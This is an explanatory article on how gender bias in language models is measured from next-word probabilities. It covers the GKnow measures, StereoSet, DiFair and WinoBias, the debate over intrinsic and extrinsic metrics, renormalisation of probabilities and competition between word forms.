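# Bias metrics separated from benchmarks: word probabilities, model preferences and prediction gaps

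## How a model's word predictions become a measure of bias

Gender bias in a language model is a tendency to assign people a gender based on stereotypes, such as treating nurses as women and pilots as men. A language model is a program that makes predictions by assigning probabilities to words, so this tendency appears in those probabilities. Researchers can give a model an unfinished sentence about a nurse and check the probabilities of "she" and "he" without having the model write anything.

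Researchers can turn those probabilities into a measure of bias in more than one way. *GKnow* (Veloso and Schütze, 2026) reported seven measures for two openly available models, Llama-3.1-8b and Olmo-7b. They fall into three kinds, and all start from the probability of a single word.

### The next token and the blank

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. The prediction is a list of probabilities, one for each word that could come next. In their example, the probabilities after "so long and thanks for" are 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that". A real model would also give a small probability to every other word in its vocabulary, including very unlikely ones such as "wasn't".

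Strictly speaking, the model predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In English, a short word like "she" is usually one token, though "She" may be a separate token with its own probability. The full list of tokens is the model's vocabulary. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens for the family that includes Llama-3.1-8b.

The probabilities come out of the last step of the computation. Once the network has processed the context, it produces a score $u$ for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities:

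$$P(w \mid \text{context}) = \frac{e^{u_w}}{\sum_{v} e^{u_v}}$$

The denominator sums over the whole vocabulary, so the probabilities add up to one, and one token's probability can rise only if others fall. Every token gets a probability above zero. The ratio between two tokens' probabilities depends only on the difference between their scores. A token whose score is about 1.39 higher than another's is four times as probable.

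To write text, the program picks a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the context and repeats the process. Researchers can measure bias by examining the probabilities before the program picks a token.

The scores come from training, in which the model repeatedly predicts the next word in an enormous body of text. It learns associations about people the same way it learns that roses and peonies are flowers. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of "The professor said that", followed by "he". A model trained on many such sentences may learn to connect professors only with male pronouns, even if no sentence in the text states that professors are men.

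Comparing the probabilities of two chosen words is an ordinary technique that is also used outside bias research. Jurafsky and Martin use it to find out whether a sentence is favourable. They end a prompt with "The sentiment of the sentence 'I like Jackie Chan' is:" and check whether "positive" or "negative" is the more probable next token. A gender bias test compares "she" and "he" in the same way.

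Left-to-right models such as Llama predict each word using only the words before it. A masked language model, of which BERT is the best-known example, fills in a blank using the words on both sides. BERT's developers trained it by selecting 15% of the tokens in a text, replacing most of them with a blank, and having the model predict the originals. As Jurafsky and Martin explain, the output for each blank is again a probability for every token in the vocabulary, which has about 30,000 tokens in BERT's case. The same measures therefore apply to both types of model, but the same sentences may not work for both. In "The ___ of Walden Pond is so beautifully ...", a masked model can use "Walden Pond" to fill in the blank, while a left-to-right model can use only "The".

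### One sentence about a nurse

One of GKnow's prompts is "The nurse is nice, isn't". Suppose a model continues it with the probabilities below, which are made up to keep the arithmetic easy.

| Next token | Role | Probability (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| "she" | expected word | 0.40 |
| "he" | opposite word | 0.10 |
| "they" | third word | 0.10 |
| all other tokens together | none | 0.40 |

The expected word is the one that fits the subject's gender, whether that gender is a fact or, as with the nurse, a stereotype. The expected word is therefore not necessarily correct. The opposite word is its counterpart for the other binary gender, and the third word here is a neutral alternative. These three are the candidate words. The model assigns the remaining 0.40 of the probability to all the other words in its vocabulary, such as "it" or "that".

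Veloso and Schütze found that Llama-3.1-8b gave "she" an average probability of 0.15 after stereotypically feminine subjects, compared with 0.55 for "he" after stereotypically masculine ones.

The first kind of measure is the probability of a chosen word, such as 0.40 for "she", 0.10 for "he" and 0.10 for "they", each averaged over many sentences. A measure of preference uses only the order of these probabilities. "She" ranks first here, so this sentence adds one to the count of examples in which the expected word is the most probable candidate. The prediction gap is the difference between the probabilities of the masculine and feminine words, here 0.30. Veloso and Schütze took this three-way division from Hadas Orgad and Yonatan Belinkov's 2022 paper *Choose Your Lenses*.

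### Factual and stereotypical gender

Whether it is a fault for a model to give "she" a probability of 0.40 and "he" 0.10 depends on the subject of the sentence. If the subject is "sister" instead of "nurse", the gap looks, if anything, too small. Being female is part of what "sister" means, and the pronoun in an English tag question has to agree with the subject, so "The sister is nice, isn't he" is a mistake. A model that gave the two pronouns equal probability in that sentence would be worse at English without being fairer. Linguists call gender that is part of a word's meaning lexical gender; Veloso and Schütze call it factual gender.

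"Nurse" has no gender in its meaning, but it has a social association with women, which Veloso and Schütze call stereotypical gender. This association can differ between cultures and change over time. Nothing in "The nurse is nice" identifies the nurse as a woman. In *DIFAIR*, Zakizadeh, Eskandari Miandoab and Pilehvar (2023) give the general rule that a model should favour a gender when the sentence specifies one and not otherwise.

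An obvious objection is that most nurses are women. The World Health Organization says women make up 85% of the global nursing workforce, according to The Week's *International Nurses Day* (2025). That is nearly six women for every man, while the invented model makes "she" only four times as probable as "he". If the model is supposed to match the world, it leans slightly too little towards "she". Training also pushes the model towards "she", because it predicts text better when it reproduces how often people write "she" after "the nurse".

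The lean is therefore reasonable as a forecast of text, but it still has no basis as a claim about the person in the sentence, who could be any of the about 4.5 million men in the workforce of 29.8 million. Bias datasets judge the lean as a claim about the person. The people who build them chose that standard because of what they think a model ought to do, and no measurement can prove the choice right.

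*StereoSet* (Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy, 2020) assumes that an ideal model shows no preference between a stereotype and its reverse. It discusses the sentence "The chef made ___ food", with "delicious" as the stereotype and "disgusting" as the reverse. Chefs probably do make delicious food, so an ideal model might prefer "delicious". The paper keeps the assumption but concedes that it "could be problematic" and leaves the matter to future work.

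Appealing to statistics also doesn't work for most of the stereotypical terms in GKnow, because 62 of the 102 are adjectives such as "gentle" and "ambitious", which labour surveys don't measure.

The line between factual and stereotypical gender is not perfectly sharp. GKnow's word lists classify "maidservant" as factually feminine but "maid" as stereotypically feminine, and their stereotypical adjectives include "feminine" and "masculine". First names count as factual, so "she" is the right answer after "Mary". Veloso and Schütze follow earlier research here and acknowledge that inferring gender from a name can be inaccurate. Clear cases like "sister" and "nurse" are unaffected, but an average over a whole category includes some words that another researcher would have classified differently.

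### GKnow, StereoSet and DiFair

The measures use sentences from three datasets. The datasets' designers were not all studying the same question, and these differences limit which measures can be used with each dataset.

**GKnow** sorts its prompts by what the gender is inferred from and what the model has to predict. Each can be one of five categories: pronouns, explicit gender words such as "female", first names, factually gendered nouns and stereotypically gendered terms. Since no category predicts itself, there are 20 combinations. The nurse prompt goes from a stereotype to a pronoun, while "She is a", with "nurse" as the expected word, goes from a pronoun to a stereotype. A prompt counts as stereotypical if it has a stereotype on either side, which covers eight of the 20 combinations. Every prompt has an expected word, but Veloso and Schütze added an opposite and a third word only where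 the model has to predict a pronoun or an explicit gender word. The third word is "they" for pronouns and "person" for explicit gender words. "They" works after "The nurse wished that" but breaks standard grammar after "isn't". The full dataset has 91,490 examples. Because running them all takes a lot of time and compute, Veloso and Schütze used a version with 6,992. They used 6,294 of these to locate the parts of the models involved in gendered predictions and the other 698 as the test set.

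**StereoSet** has 16,995 items covering gender, profession, race and religion. Each item offers three completions: one stereotypical, one anti-stereotypical and one unrelated to the context. For "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys", they are "soft", "determined" and "fish". This sentence gives the gender and the model predicts the trait, the reverse of the nurse prompt, so the anti-stereotypical word need not belong to the other gender. Some items are single sentences with a blank, including 1,026 about gender. In others, the model chooses a follow-up sentence. Crowdworkers in the United States wrote the items, so the stereotypes are American by design. Five other people then classified each item's completions, and Nadeem and colleagues kept the 83% of items on which at least three agreed. Veloso and Schütze used the 104 single-sentence gender items in which the blank comes last.

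**DiFair** has 2,506 sentences from the English Wikipedia and Reddit, each with one gendered word blanked out. In the 984 gender-specific sentences, another part of the sentence determines the gender, as in "So the gentleman was let go from ___ contract". The other 1,522, such as "___ died praying to god to forgive the assailants", are gender-neutral. Two annotators sorted the candidate sentences independently, and Zakizadeh and colleagues discarded the 13.4% on which they disagreed. They also replaced many names and dates with random ones so that a model could not recall a known person. Any word on DiFair's lists of paired words, from "he" and "she" to "wizard" and "witch", can count as a masculine or feminine completion, and no sentence has its own expected answer. Zakizadeh and colleagues built the dataset for masked models, and some of its sentences don't work as tests for other kinds.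 In "On 07, oct 1940, ___ gave birth to a daughter", the clue comes after the blank, so a left-to-right model has to predict the word without it. Veloso and Schütze kept only the sentences that end in the blank, which left 63 gender-neutral and 49 gender-specific ones.

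## Treating the metric and the dataset as separate choices

Veloso and Schütze applied their seven measures to sentences from StereoSet and DiFair, as far as each dataset allowed, and did not report either benchmark's own score. Orgad and Belinkov (2022) argued for this approach in *Choose Your Lenses*, a position paper on how researchers test language systems for gender bias.

They start by treating a benchmark as two components, a dataset and a metric. The metric is the method for calculating a model's bias from what the model does on the dataset. Researchers usually adopt both together, although they could often use the same metric with many datasets or the same dataset with many metrics.

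When two bias tests use different datasets and different metrics, a disagreement between their results could come from either. Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2022) used two such tests to measure stereotypes in *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations*. On StereoSet, they counted how often a model gave the stereotypical sentence a higher probability than the anti-stereotypical one. On BOLD, a collection of sentence openings from Wikipedia, they had models write continuations and trained a classifier to score them. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) attributes conflicting findings in the field to this kind of mismatch, and uses the same metrics on both sides of its own comparison.

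### Several metrics on the WinoBias sentences

Orgad and Belinkov's main example is WinoBias, a 2018 dataset for coreference resolution, the task of working out which expressions in a text refer to the same person or thing. *Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2024) quotes one of its sentences: "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients." A twin sentence replaces "he" with "she", and in both the pronoun refers to the physician. The twin is called anti-stereotypical because it goes against the stereotype of physicians as men. A good system gets both sentences right, but most do much worse on the anti-stereotypical ones.

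The metric published with WinoBias is the difference in performance between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences. Other metrics can give quite different results for the same answers. For example, an invented system is tested on 100 stereotypical and 100 anti-stereotypical sentences, with "he" in half of each group and "she" in the other half. It gets 90 of the stereotypical sentences and 60 of the anti-stereotypical ones right, and does equally well with both pronouns.

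| Metric | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Performance gap by stereotype (the original metric) | 90% − 60% | 30 points |
| Share of stereotypical choices | (90 + 40) ÷ 200 | 65% |
| Performance gap between "he" and "she" sentences | 75% − 75% | 0 points |

The 40 in the middle row are the anti-stereotypical sentences that the system gets wrong. If the system always picks one of the two people, each of these wrong answers is a stereotypical choice, and the share of stereotypical choices is always 50% plus half the performance gap. The two numbers therefore carry the same information. This formula can fail only when a system links the pronoun to neither person.

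The gap between "he" and "she" sentences is zero because the system fails equally often on female physicians and male secretaries, so someone who ran only this metric would report no bias. Orgad and Belinkov list all three metrics as feasible on WinoBias.

Researchers can also use these sentences without a coreference system or labels showing whom each pronoun refers to. They compare the probabilities a language model gives to the two versions of a sentence and count how often the stereotypical version is more probable.

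Researchers can also measure bias inside the model, which represents each word as a long list of numbers, called a vector, before it predicts anything. They can feed in the WinoBias sentences, extract the vectors, and check whether the one for "secretary" is closer to the vectors of feminine words than to those of masculine words. Orgad and Belinkov suggest that running an internal measure on WinoBias may help connect that measure to the model's behaviour, because the model's coreference answers are available for the same sentences.

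Orgad and Belinkov acknowledge that each combination of metric and dataset amounts to a different definition of gender bias, and that studies are already hard to compare because so many definitions are in use. To address this, they propose holding either the metric or the dataset fixed while varying the other.

### Metrics with and without correct answers

Orgad and Belinkov sort metrics into three groups. One group, *extrinsic performance* metrics, compares how well a model does for different genders, so it needs a dataset labeled with correct answers. Orgad and Belinkov give the example of a system that filters job applications, where the true positive rate is the share of qualified candidates the system accepts. If it accepts 80% of the qualified men and 60% of the qualified women, the gap is 20 percentage points, and the harm is obvious because qualified women miss out on jobs.

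*Extrinsic prediction* metrics also use the model's output, but don't treat any answer as correct. An example is the difference between the probabilities of "he is an engineer" and "she is an engineer".

*Intrinsic* metrics use the model's vectors. The best known, the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), can show, for instance, that "career" lies closer to male names and "family" closer to female ones. Orgad and Belinkov object that nobody knows what such a result means for the system's users, so they want researchers to rely more on extrinsic metrics.

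This argument is much stronger for performance metrics than for prediction metrics. A gap in the true positive rate describes people being turned away. A gap of 0.30 between "she" and "he" after "The nurse is nice, isn't" harms nobody by itself, so someone still has to show what it leads to. Veloso and Schütze cite Orgad and Belinkov when they choose to focus on extrinsic metrics, but they list their measures in the prediction columns, where the link to harm is less direct.

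Orgad and Belinkov set out the possible combinations in a table with 19 rows of datasets and 14 columns of metrics. Four of the columns cover extrinsic prediction:

- how often the prediction changes when the gender in the example changes
- how often the model prefers the stereotypical option
- the prediction gap between male and female
- the language model's predictions on target words, meaning the probabilities of chosen words

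GKnow uses the last three. Veloso and Schütze classify P_exp, P_opp and P_other as predictions on target words, the preference shares as model preference, and Δ as the prediction gap.

Orgad and Belinkov also reviewed 36 papers, mostly on methods for reducing gender bias, and report that a third used only intrinsic metrics. (They later write "most studies", but 13 of the papers they list used no extrinsic metric, which is about a third.) Only two papers used more than three extrinsic metrics on any task, and Orgad and Belinkov co-wrote one of them. Few papers explained their choice of metric.

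Convenience may be part of the reason, since intrinsic metrics can be computed on almost any text, while performance metrics require correct answers, which few of the datasets contain.

### The dispute over what counts as intrinsic

The count of papers depends on how metrics are classified, and Orgad and Belinkov do not always classify them the same way. They list a 2019 paper by Bordia and Bowman among those with no extrinsic metric, but their table puts that paper's measure in an extrinsic column. They also call the number of stereotypical choices a performance measure when they discuss WinoBias, but a prediction measure in their appendix.

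The columns within the prediction group also overlap. The appendix illustrates predictions on target words by comparing the probabilities of "he" and "she" in the sentence "The programmer said that ___ would finish the work tomorrow". Δ makes almost the same comparison, but Veloso and Schütze classify it under the prediction gap. In the appendix, they acknowledge that the two categories are similar, but keep them separate because researchers can measure predictions on target words with many more datasets.

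"Prediction gap" can refer to two different comparisons, so a reader needs to see the formula. EEC, which researchers use to test sentiment analysis, is one of the datasets that originally came with a prediction gap. The researcher changes the gender of the person in the sentence and compares the system's scores for the two versions. In GKnow, the sentence stays the same and the researcher compares two possible next words.

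Researchers also disagree about whether a word's probability is an extrinsic measure. Nadeem and colleagues described StereoSet's test as intrinsic. Cao and colleagues do too, and use "extrinsic" only for the output of a system on a downstream task, such as detecting toxic comments. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar, who also co-wrote DiFair, define intrinsic evaluation in *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2025) as evaluation within the language modelling task itself, typically from token probabilities. By that definition, all seven of GKnow's measures are intrinsic. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) also counts metrics based on predicted words as intrinsic, and *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) still calls StereoSet an intrinsic benchmark.

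Two other papers make a distinction similar to Orgad and Belinkov's. *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs* (2025) also separates representations from outputs. *Fair Enough* (2023) describes two lines of work, one on the geometry of vectors and one on performance differences in downstream tasks. GKnow's measures on stereotypical sentences fit neither category.

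Lum and colleagues explain part of this confusion historically. The distinction was clear for early word vectors, which predicted nothing until someone built a system on top of them, but a language model predicts words without any added system. Later, some researchers began to use "intrinsic" for anything measured before fine-tuning, which is additional training for a particular task. By that definition, even a question-answering test is intrinsic if researchers run it before fine-tuning.

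They also argue that the line between intrinsic and extrinsic measurements often depends on implementation. Suppose a model gives "she" a probability of 0.40 as the next word in a sentence. A researcher can read that number directly, which many would call an intrinsic measurement. Or the researcher can have the model complete the sentence 1,000 times and count how often the next word is "she", which looks like an extrinsic test of generated text. The count will be about 400, give or take 15 or so, and the share gets closer to 0.40 with more completions. Both procedures estimate the same quantity, provided the program samples from the model's unaltered probabilities.

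The argument is convincing for probabilities, but it doesn't remove the distinction altogether, because sampling words can't reveal the distance between two vectors. The dispute is therefore about measures that use probabilities without a downstream task, as all of GKnow's measures do.

In GKnow, factual sentences such as "The sister is nice, isn't" have a correct answer, so %exp measures accuracy among the candidate words. That makes it a performance metric under Orgad and Belinkov's definitions. On "The nurse is nice, isn't", the same formula is a prediction metric. The category therefore depends on the dataset as well as the metric, even when a researcher chooses the two separately.

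### Czarnowska and colleagues' general formulas

Since the labels are so unsettled, it is safer to describe a metric by its calculation. Czarnowska, Vyas and Shah (2021) did this for extrinsic metrics in *Quantifying Social Biases in NLP*. They went through 146 papers, found 26 metrics that met their criteria, and showed that 22 of them are versions of three general formulas. The simplest compares groups in pairs:

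$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\{t_i,\,t_j\}\subset T} d\big(\phi(S^{t_i}),\ \phi(S^{t_j})\big)$$

Here $T$ is the set of groups, and $S^{t}$ contains the test sentences about group $t$. The scoring function $\phi$ turns a set of sentences into a score, and the comparison function $d$ compares two scores. $N$ is a normalising number, typically the number of pairs.

With two groups, women and men, the sum has only one term. If $\phi$ is the true positive rate and $d$ is subtraction, the formula gives the gap from the job application example. If $\phi$ is the average probability of the label "positive", the formula gives a metric for sentiment analysis. Changing $d$ from subtraction to division gives a ratio. Many separately named metrics differ only in settings like these.

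Another formula compares each group with a background, such as all the test sentences or a privileged group. The remaining formula passes all the groups' scores to $d$ at once, so $d$ can be, for example, their standard deviation.

Each formula also has a version for datasets that repeat the same sentence for every group, as in "I like Anna" and "I like Adam". That version compares the variants of each sentence and then averages over sentences. The basic version calculates one score per group from all its sentences and compares only those scores.

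Writing metrics this way exposes mistakes. One published metric, the Disparity Score, adds up the differences between all pairs of groups but divides by the number of groups. For $n$ groups there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so the result is $(n-1)/2$ times the average difference. That is half the average for two groups, and 3.5 times the average for the eight gender groups that Czarnowska and colleagues used in their own tests. Czarnowska and colleagues also found two other influential metrics with no normalisation. Such scores aren't comparable between studies that use different numbers of groups, because they can differ even when the models behave identically.

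GKnow's measures are outside the scope of this survey. Czarnowska and colleagues excluded metrics based on a model's prediction of a sensitive attribute such as gender, and they do not count language modelling as a downstream task. The shape of the formula still carries over. For $n$ sentences $s_1, \dots, s_n$, a gap like Δ is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} d\big(P(\text{masculine word}\mid s_j),\ P(\text{feminine word}\mid s_j)\big)$$

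The groups distinguish input sentences in the original formulas but output words here. P_exp has a scoring function but no comparison function, so it is evidence about bias only when a researcher compares it with something, such as P_opp or the same model's P_exp before a change.

Czarnowska and colleagues also separate metrics that use a model's final decisions from those that use its probabilities, and recommend using at least one of each. Probabilities can reveal differences too small to change a decision, and decisions show whether the differences affect the outcome. Veloso and Schütze's set includes both kinds, with preference shares serving as the decisions. The terminology is again inconsistent, because Czarnowska and colleagues call the metrics that use decisions "prediction based", while Orgad and Belinkov's extrinsic prediction group includes metrics that use probabilities.

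### What each dataset has to supply

A formula is usable only if the dataset contains the words it uses. The table shows what each of GKnow's measures needs and which of the three datasets provides it.

| Measure | What the dataset must supply | GKnow | StereoSet | DiFair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P_exp | An expected word | Yes | Yes, the stereotypical word | No |
| P_opp | An opposite word | Only for pronouns and explicit gender words | Yes, the anti-stereotypical word | No |
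| P_other | A third word | Only for pronouns and explicit gender words; neutral | Yes, the unrelated word | No |
| %exp, %opp, %other | All the candidate words | Only for pronouns and explicit gender words | Yes | No |
| Δ | A masculine and a feminine word | Only for pronouns and explicit gender words | No | Yes, from its word lists |

No measure works on all three datasets, because StereoSet supports every measure except Δ and DiFair supports only Δ. Orgad and Belinkov's table likewise leaves the prediction gap blank for StereoSet, whose options need not differ in gender.

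A "no" in the table means that the measure would be possible with extra work. Veloso and Schütze did this work for part of GKnow by adding the opposite and third words. Orgad and Belinkov use a special mark for metrics that become possible once every example has a counterpart of the other gender.

Zakizadeh and Pilehvar did something similar with StereoSet. One original item offers "nurturing" and "masculine" as descriptions of someone's mother. They turned it into two items, one comparing a nurturing mother with a nurturing father and the other a masculine father with a masculine mother. The options in each item now differ only in gender, so it makes sense to measure the gap between the masculine and feminine versions. But they also rewrote or removed faulty sentences, and went from 252 items to 223. Because the result is a new dataset, its scores shouldn't be reported as StereoSet scores.

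*No LLM is Free From Bias* (2025) adapts the test procedure so that existing datasets can cover types of bias they were not built for. In one of its methods, the model receives a sentence with a blank, a list of choices and an instruction to pick one. This works with models that only return text, but it measures how the model responds to an instruction as well as which word it favours.

When Veloso and Schütze reused datasets, the biggest drawback was losing sentences. Only 63 of DiFair's gender-neutral sentences (about 4%) and 49 of its gender-specific sentences (about 5%) end in the blank.

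Veloso and Schütze's 104 StereoSet items are about a tenth of the dataset's single-sentence items on gender, but Nadeem and colleagues put 75% of the target terms and their items in a hidden test set. If Veloso and Schütze started from the same 252 items as Zakizadeh and Pilehvar, they lost about three fifths of them.

Samples of this size give imprecise results. If a model prefers the stereotypical word in 65% of 104 items, the 95% margin of error is about nine percentage points. Across DiFair's 49 gender-specific sentences, changing one sentence's gap from 0 to 1 moves the average by two points.

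The remaining sentences are also not a random sample of the originals. The filter removes most sentences in which the missing word is a subject pronoun, because English sentences seldom end in "he" or "she". GKnow's prompts, by contrast, include many tag questions in which the next word is "she" or "he".

Veloso and Schütze could have kept more sentences by putting each candidate word in the blank and comparing the probabilities of the complete sentences, as researchers do with language models on WinoBias. But the words after the blank would then affect the result, and the measure would no longer be the probability of a single next word.

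## The probabilities of the expected, opposite and third words

P_exp is the average probability that a model gives to the expected word. If a test has $n$ sentences $s_1, \dots, s_n$, and $e_j$ is the expected word for sentence $s_j$, then

$$P_{exp} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} P(e_j \mid s_j)$$

P_opp and P_other use the same formula, with the opposite or the third word in place of $e_j$. The expected word changes from sentence to sentence, so P_exp averages the probability of "she" in some sentences with that of "he" in others.

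This example has only one sentence, so no averaging is needed. For "The nurse is nice, isn't", the invented model has a P_exp of 0.40, a P_opp of 0.10 and a P_other of 0.10. These are raw probabilities over the whole vocabulary. They add up to 0.60, and the other 0.40 belongs to words outside the test.

### Raw and renormalised probabilities

To renormalise, a researcher divides each of the three probabilities by their sum:

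$$\frac{0.40}{0.60} = 0.67 \qquad \frac{0.10}{0.60} = 0.17 \qquad \frac{0.10}{0.60} = 0.17$$

The results add up to one, apart from rounding, and "she" is still four times as probable as "he". Applying softmax to only the three candidates' scores gives the same numbers.

Renormalising discards the sum of the three probabilities, 0.60. A second model that gave the three words 0.004, 0.001 and 0.001 would have the same renormalised probabilities, although it would almost never write any of them. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues, 2023) calls this sum the probability mass on answer choices and uses it to check how much a result can depend on words outside the list.

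The words being compared can have a very low total probability. *Guilt by Association* (Chen, West and Gonen, 2026) examined next-word probabilities after sentences such as "Someone walked past a cosmetics store." It left out instruction-tuned models, which have had extra training to follow instructions, because they gave pronouns such as "She" and "He" negligible probability. Renormalising the two pronouns' probabilities to sum to 1 would have hidden how small they were.

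Raw probabilities have the opposite weakness, because they depend heavily on how many other ways a sentence can continue. Some of GKnow's prompts ask for a gender word, as in "Usually, what gender are [subject]? They are typically". On these prompts, Veloso and Schütze report that Llama gave the expected word an average raw probability of 0.07 after factually feminine nouns such as "sister" and 0.08 after feminine stereotypes such as "nurse". Most of the probability probably went to other continuations in both cases, so the slightly lower figure for factual nouns is not good evidence that the model associates "sister" with women less strongly than "nurse".

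The two versions can also lead to different conclusions across several sentences. For example, a second sentence might lean just as strongly the other way, but with the model assigning little probability to any of the three candidates.

| | Expected | Opposite | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sentence, raw | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Second sentence, raw | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Average of the raw probabilities | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
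| Average after renormalising each sentence | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.17 |

The raw averages show a lean of almost three to one towards the expected word, but the renormalised averages show no lean. Renormalising gives each sentence equal weight, while raw averaging gives more weight to sentences where the model is likely to use one of the candidate words. The raw averages are therefore closer to what a reader of the model's text would encounter.

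Renormalised probabilities also depend on which candidates are on the list. Without "they", P_exp for the nurse sentence would be 0.80 instead of 0.67, even though the model is the same.

### The figures for Llama and Olmo

Veloso and Schütze report these averages, in percent, for the two models before any intervention:

| Model | Sentences | P_exp | P_opp | P_other | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
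| Llama-3.1-8b | GKnow, stereotypical | 67.66 | 28.90 | 3.43 | 99.99 |
| Llama-3.1-8b | GKnow, factual | 91.49 | 7.17 | 1.33 | 99.99 |
| Llama-3.1-8b | StereoSet | 65.26 | 26.27 | 8.48 | 100.01 |
| Olmo-7b | GKnow, stereotypical | 63.66 | 26.62 | 9.72 | 100.00 |
| Olmo-7b | GKnow, factual | 90.07 | 7.95 | 1.98 | 100.00 |
| Olmo-7b | StereoSet | 65.55 | 26.63 | 7.82 | 100.00 |

Every row adds up to 100 apart from rounding, so the probabilities are almost certainly renormalised. This is an inference, because Veloso and Schütze define P_exp as the probability of the expected token and don't mention rescaling. But raw probabilities would add up to 100 only if the models gave almost no probability to the rest of the vocabulary. It would also be strange if StereoSet's unrelated words, such as "fish" in the sentence about girls and boys, received 8% of the probability across the whole vocabulary.

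The raw probabilities in the paper's appendix support the inference. They come from the training prompts, which use the same templates as the test prompts. The stereotypical training prompts fall into four groups, since the subject can be feminine or masculine and the missing word can be a pronoun or a gender word. Llama's raw probability for the expected word averages about 22% across these groups, compared with 67.66% in the table.

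Both models respond much more strongly to facts than to stereotypes. Llama's P_exp is almost 13 times its P_opp on factual prompts, but only 2.3 times on stereotypical ones. The stereotypical ratio is still well above one, the value that would mean no stereotypical lean.

A lower P_exp does not by itself show that a model is less biased, so it has to be read together with P_opp. On stereotypical prompts, Olmo's P_exp is four points lower than Llama's, but its P_opp is lower too, and its ratio of 2.4 is about the same as Llama's. Olmo gives a larger share of the probability to the third word, which leaves less for the other two.

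### What the average over genders conceals

The appendix to the GKnow paper gives the raw probability of the expected pronoun for each gender:

| Source of the subject's gender | Llama, "she" | Llama, "he" | Olmo, "she" | Olmo, "he" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit gender word | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| First name | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Factually gendered noun | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
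| Stereotype | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.09 | 0.36 |

For stereotypical subjects, the two genders average 0.35 in Llama and 0.22 in Olmo. Neither average is close to the probability for either gender.

One possible explanation is a masculine default. A model that gave "he" a probability of 0.55 and "she" 0.15 after every subject, whether nurse or pilot, would match Llama's stereotype row exactly, even though stereotypes had no effect on its predictions. Its P_exp would be 0.35, the average of "she" for nurses and "he" for pilots. Its P_opp, the average of "he" for nurses and "she" for pilots, would also be 0.35.

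Llama can't just be favoring "he" on every prompt, because its P_exp on the stereotypical test prompts is far above its P_opp. It may still have a masculine default in addition to its stereotypes. Comparing the two averages would not reveal this default, because a constant preference for "he" raises both when the set has equal numbers of feminine and masculine subjects. A researcher has to report results for each gender separately to find it.

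In the factual rows, where the sentence makes the subject's gender clear, both models give "she" and "he" fairly similar probabilities, and "she" is slightly more probable for first names. The large difference appears only when the gender is open, so it does not come from a general tendency to give "she" a low probability.

The word lists may contribute to the low probability of "she". GKnow's feminine stereotypes include "honest", "loyal", "polite" and "trustworthy", and its feminine occupations include "vet" and "therapist". Few people would be surprised by "he" after "The honest person". The masculine occupations, such as "brickmason", "truck driver" and "roofer", are more obviously gendered. A low probability for "she" can therefore mean that the model has a masculine default, or that GKnow labels a word feminine when the model barely associates it with women.

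### Choosing which words to count

A researcher testing whether a model favours women or men must choose words to represent each gender. An example in the GKnow paper shows how much this choice can matter. Veloso and Schütze gave Olmo the prompt "Usually, what gender (men or women) are doctors? They are typically", then repeated it with the options reversed. The table shows the raw probabilities in percent.

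| Order of the options | "male" | "men" | "female" | "women" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| men or women | 17.47 | 16.23 | 6.93 | 12.56 |
| women or men | 11.70 | 11.04 | 8.88 | 16.31 |

In the second row, comparing "male" with "female" shows a masculine lean, but comparing "men" with "women" shows a feminine one. The two masculine words total 22.74 and the two feminine words total 25.19, which is a slight feminine lean. In the first row, the masculine words score higher in every comparison. Veloso and Schütze decided against prompts that list the options because the order of the options had a strong effect.

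The underlying problem is that a model spreads its probability over every way of expressing an idea. In *Surface Form Competition*, Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named this problem after the surface forms, or exact strings, that compete for the same probability. In their example, a model must choose what a person should use to submerge himself in water. The best option listed is "whirlpool bath", but the model may give much of its probability to "bathtub", which isn't listed. Another option, "puddle", can then get a higher probability than "whirlpool bath" even if the model strongly favours some kind of bath. Forms that differ only in a capital letter also compete.

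With GKnow's prompts, a model can put probability on words that express the expected gender but aren't among the candidates. After "The nurse wished that", a model can continue with "she" or with "her shift would end". Both "she" and "her" mark the nurse as a woman, but only "she" is the expected word. The expected answer to "The gender of the nurturing person is? Answer:" is "Female" with a capital F, so any probability on "female" or "woman" also falls outside the candidates.

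Researchers can reduce the problem by adding up the probabilities of several forms of a word. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (Gao and Kreiss, 2025) counts "him", "his" and "himself" together with "he", and does the same for the forms of "she" and "they". Chen and colleagues likewise sum the probabilities of feminine tokens and, separately, of masculine tokens. DiFair instead calculates its gap using only the most probable word from each gender's list.

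Summing requires the two lists to be equally complete. If the masculine list contains more of the words that could fill a blank than the feminine one, the model will seem to favour men. Using only the most probable word makes the result less sensitive to the length of the lists, but misses cases in which many feminine words each have a moderate probability.

*Agree to Disagree?* (2025), which compares methods for testing whether models use the wrong pronouns for people, avoids part of the difficulty by comparing only pronouns in the same grammatical case. The grammar around the blank determines the case, so the test compares "he" with "she", or "him" with "her", but never "he" with "her".

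Nobody can list every possible form, but Wiegreffe and colleagues found that the unlisted forms can't change which candidate comes first if their total probability is smaller than the difference between the top two candidates. Even if all of that probability belonged to synonyms of the runner-up, the leader would stay ahead.

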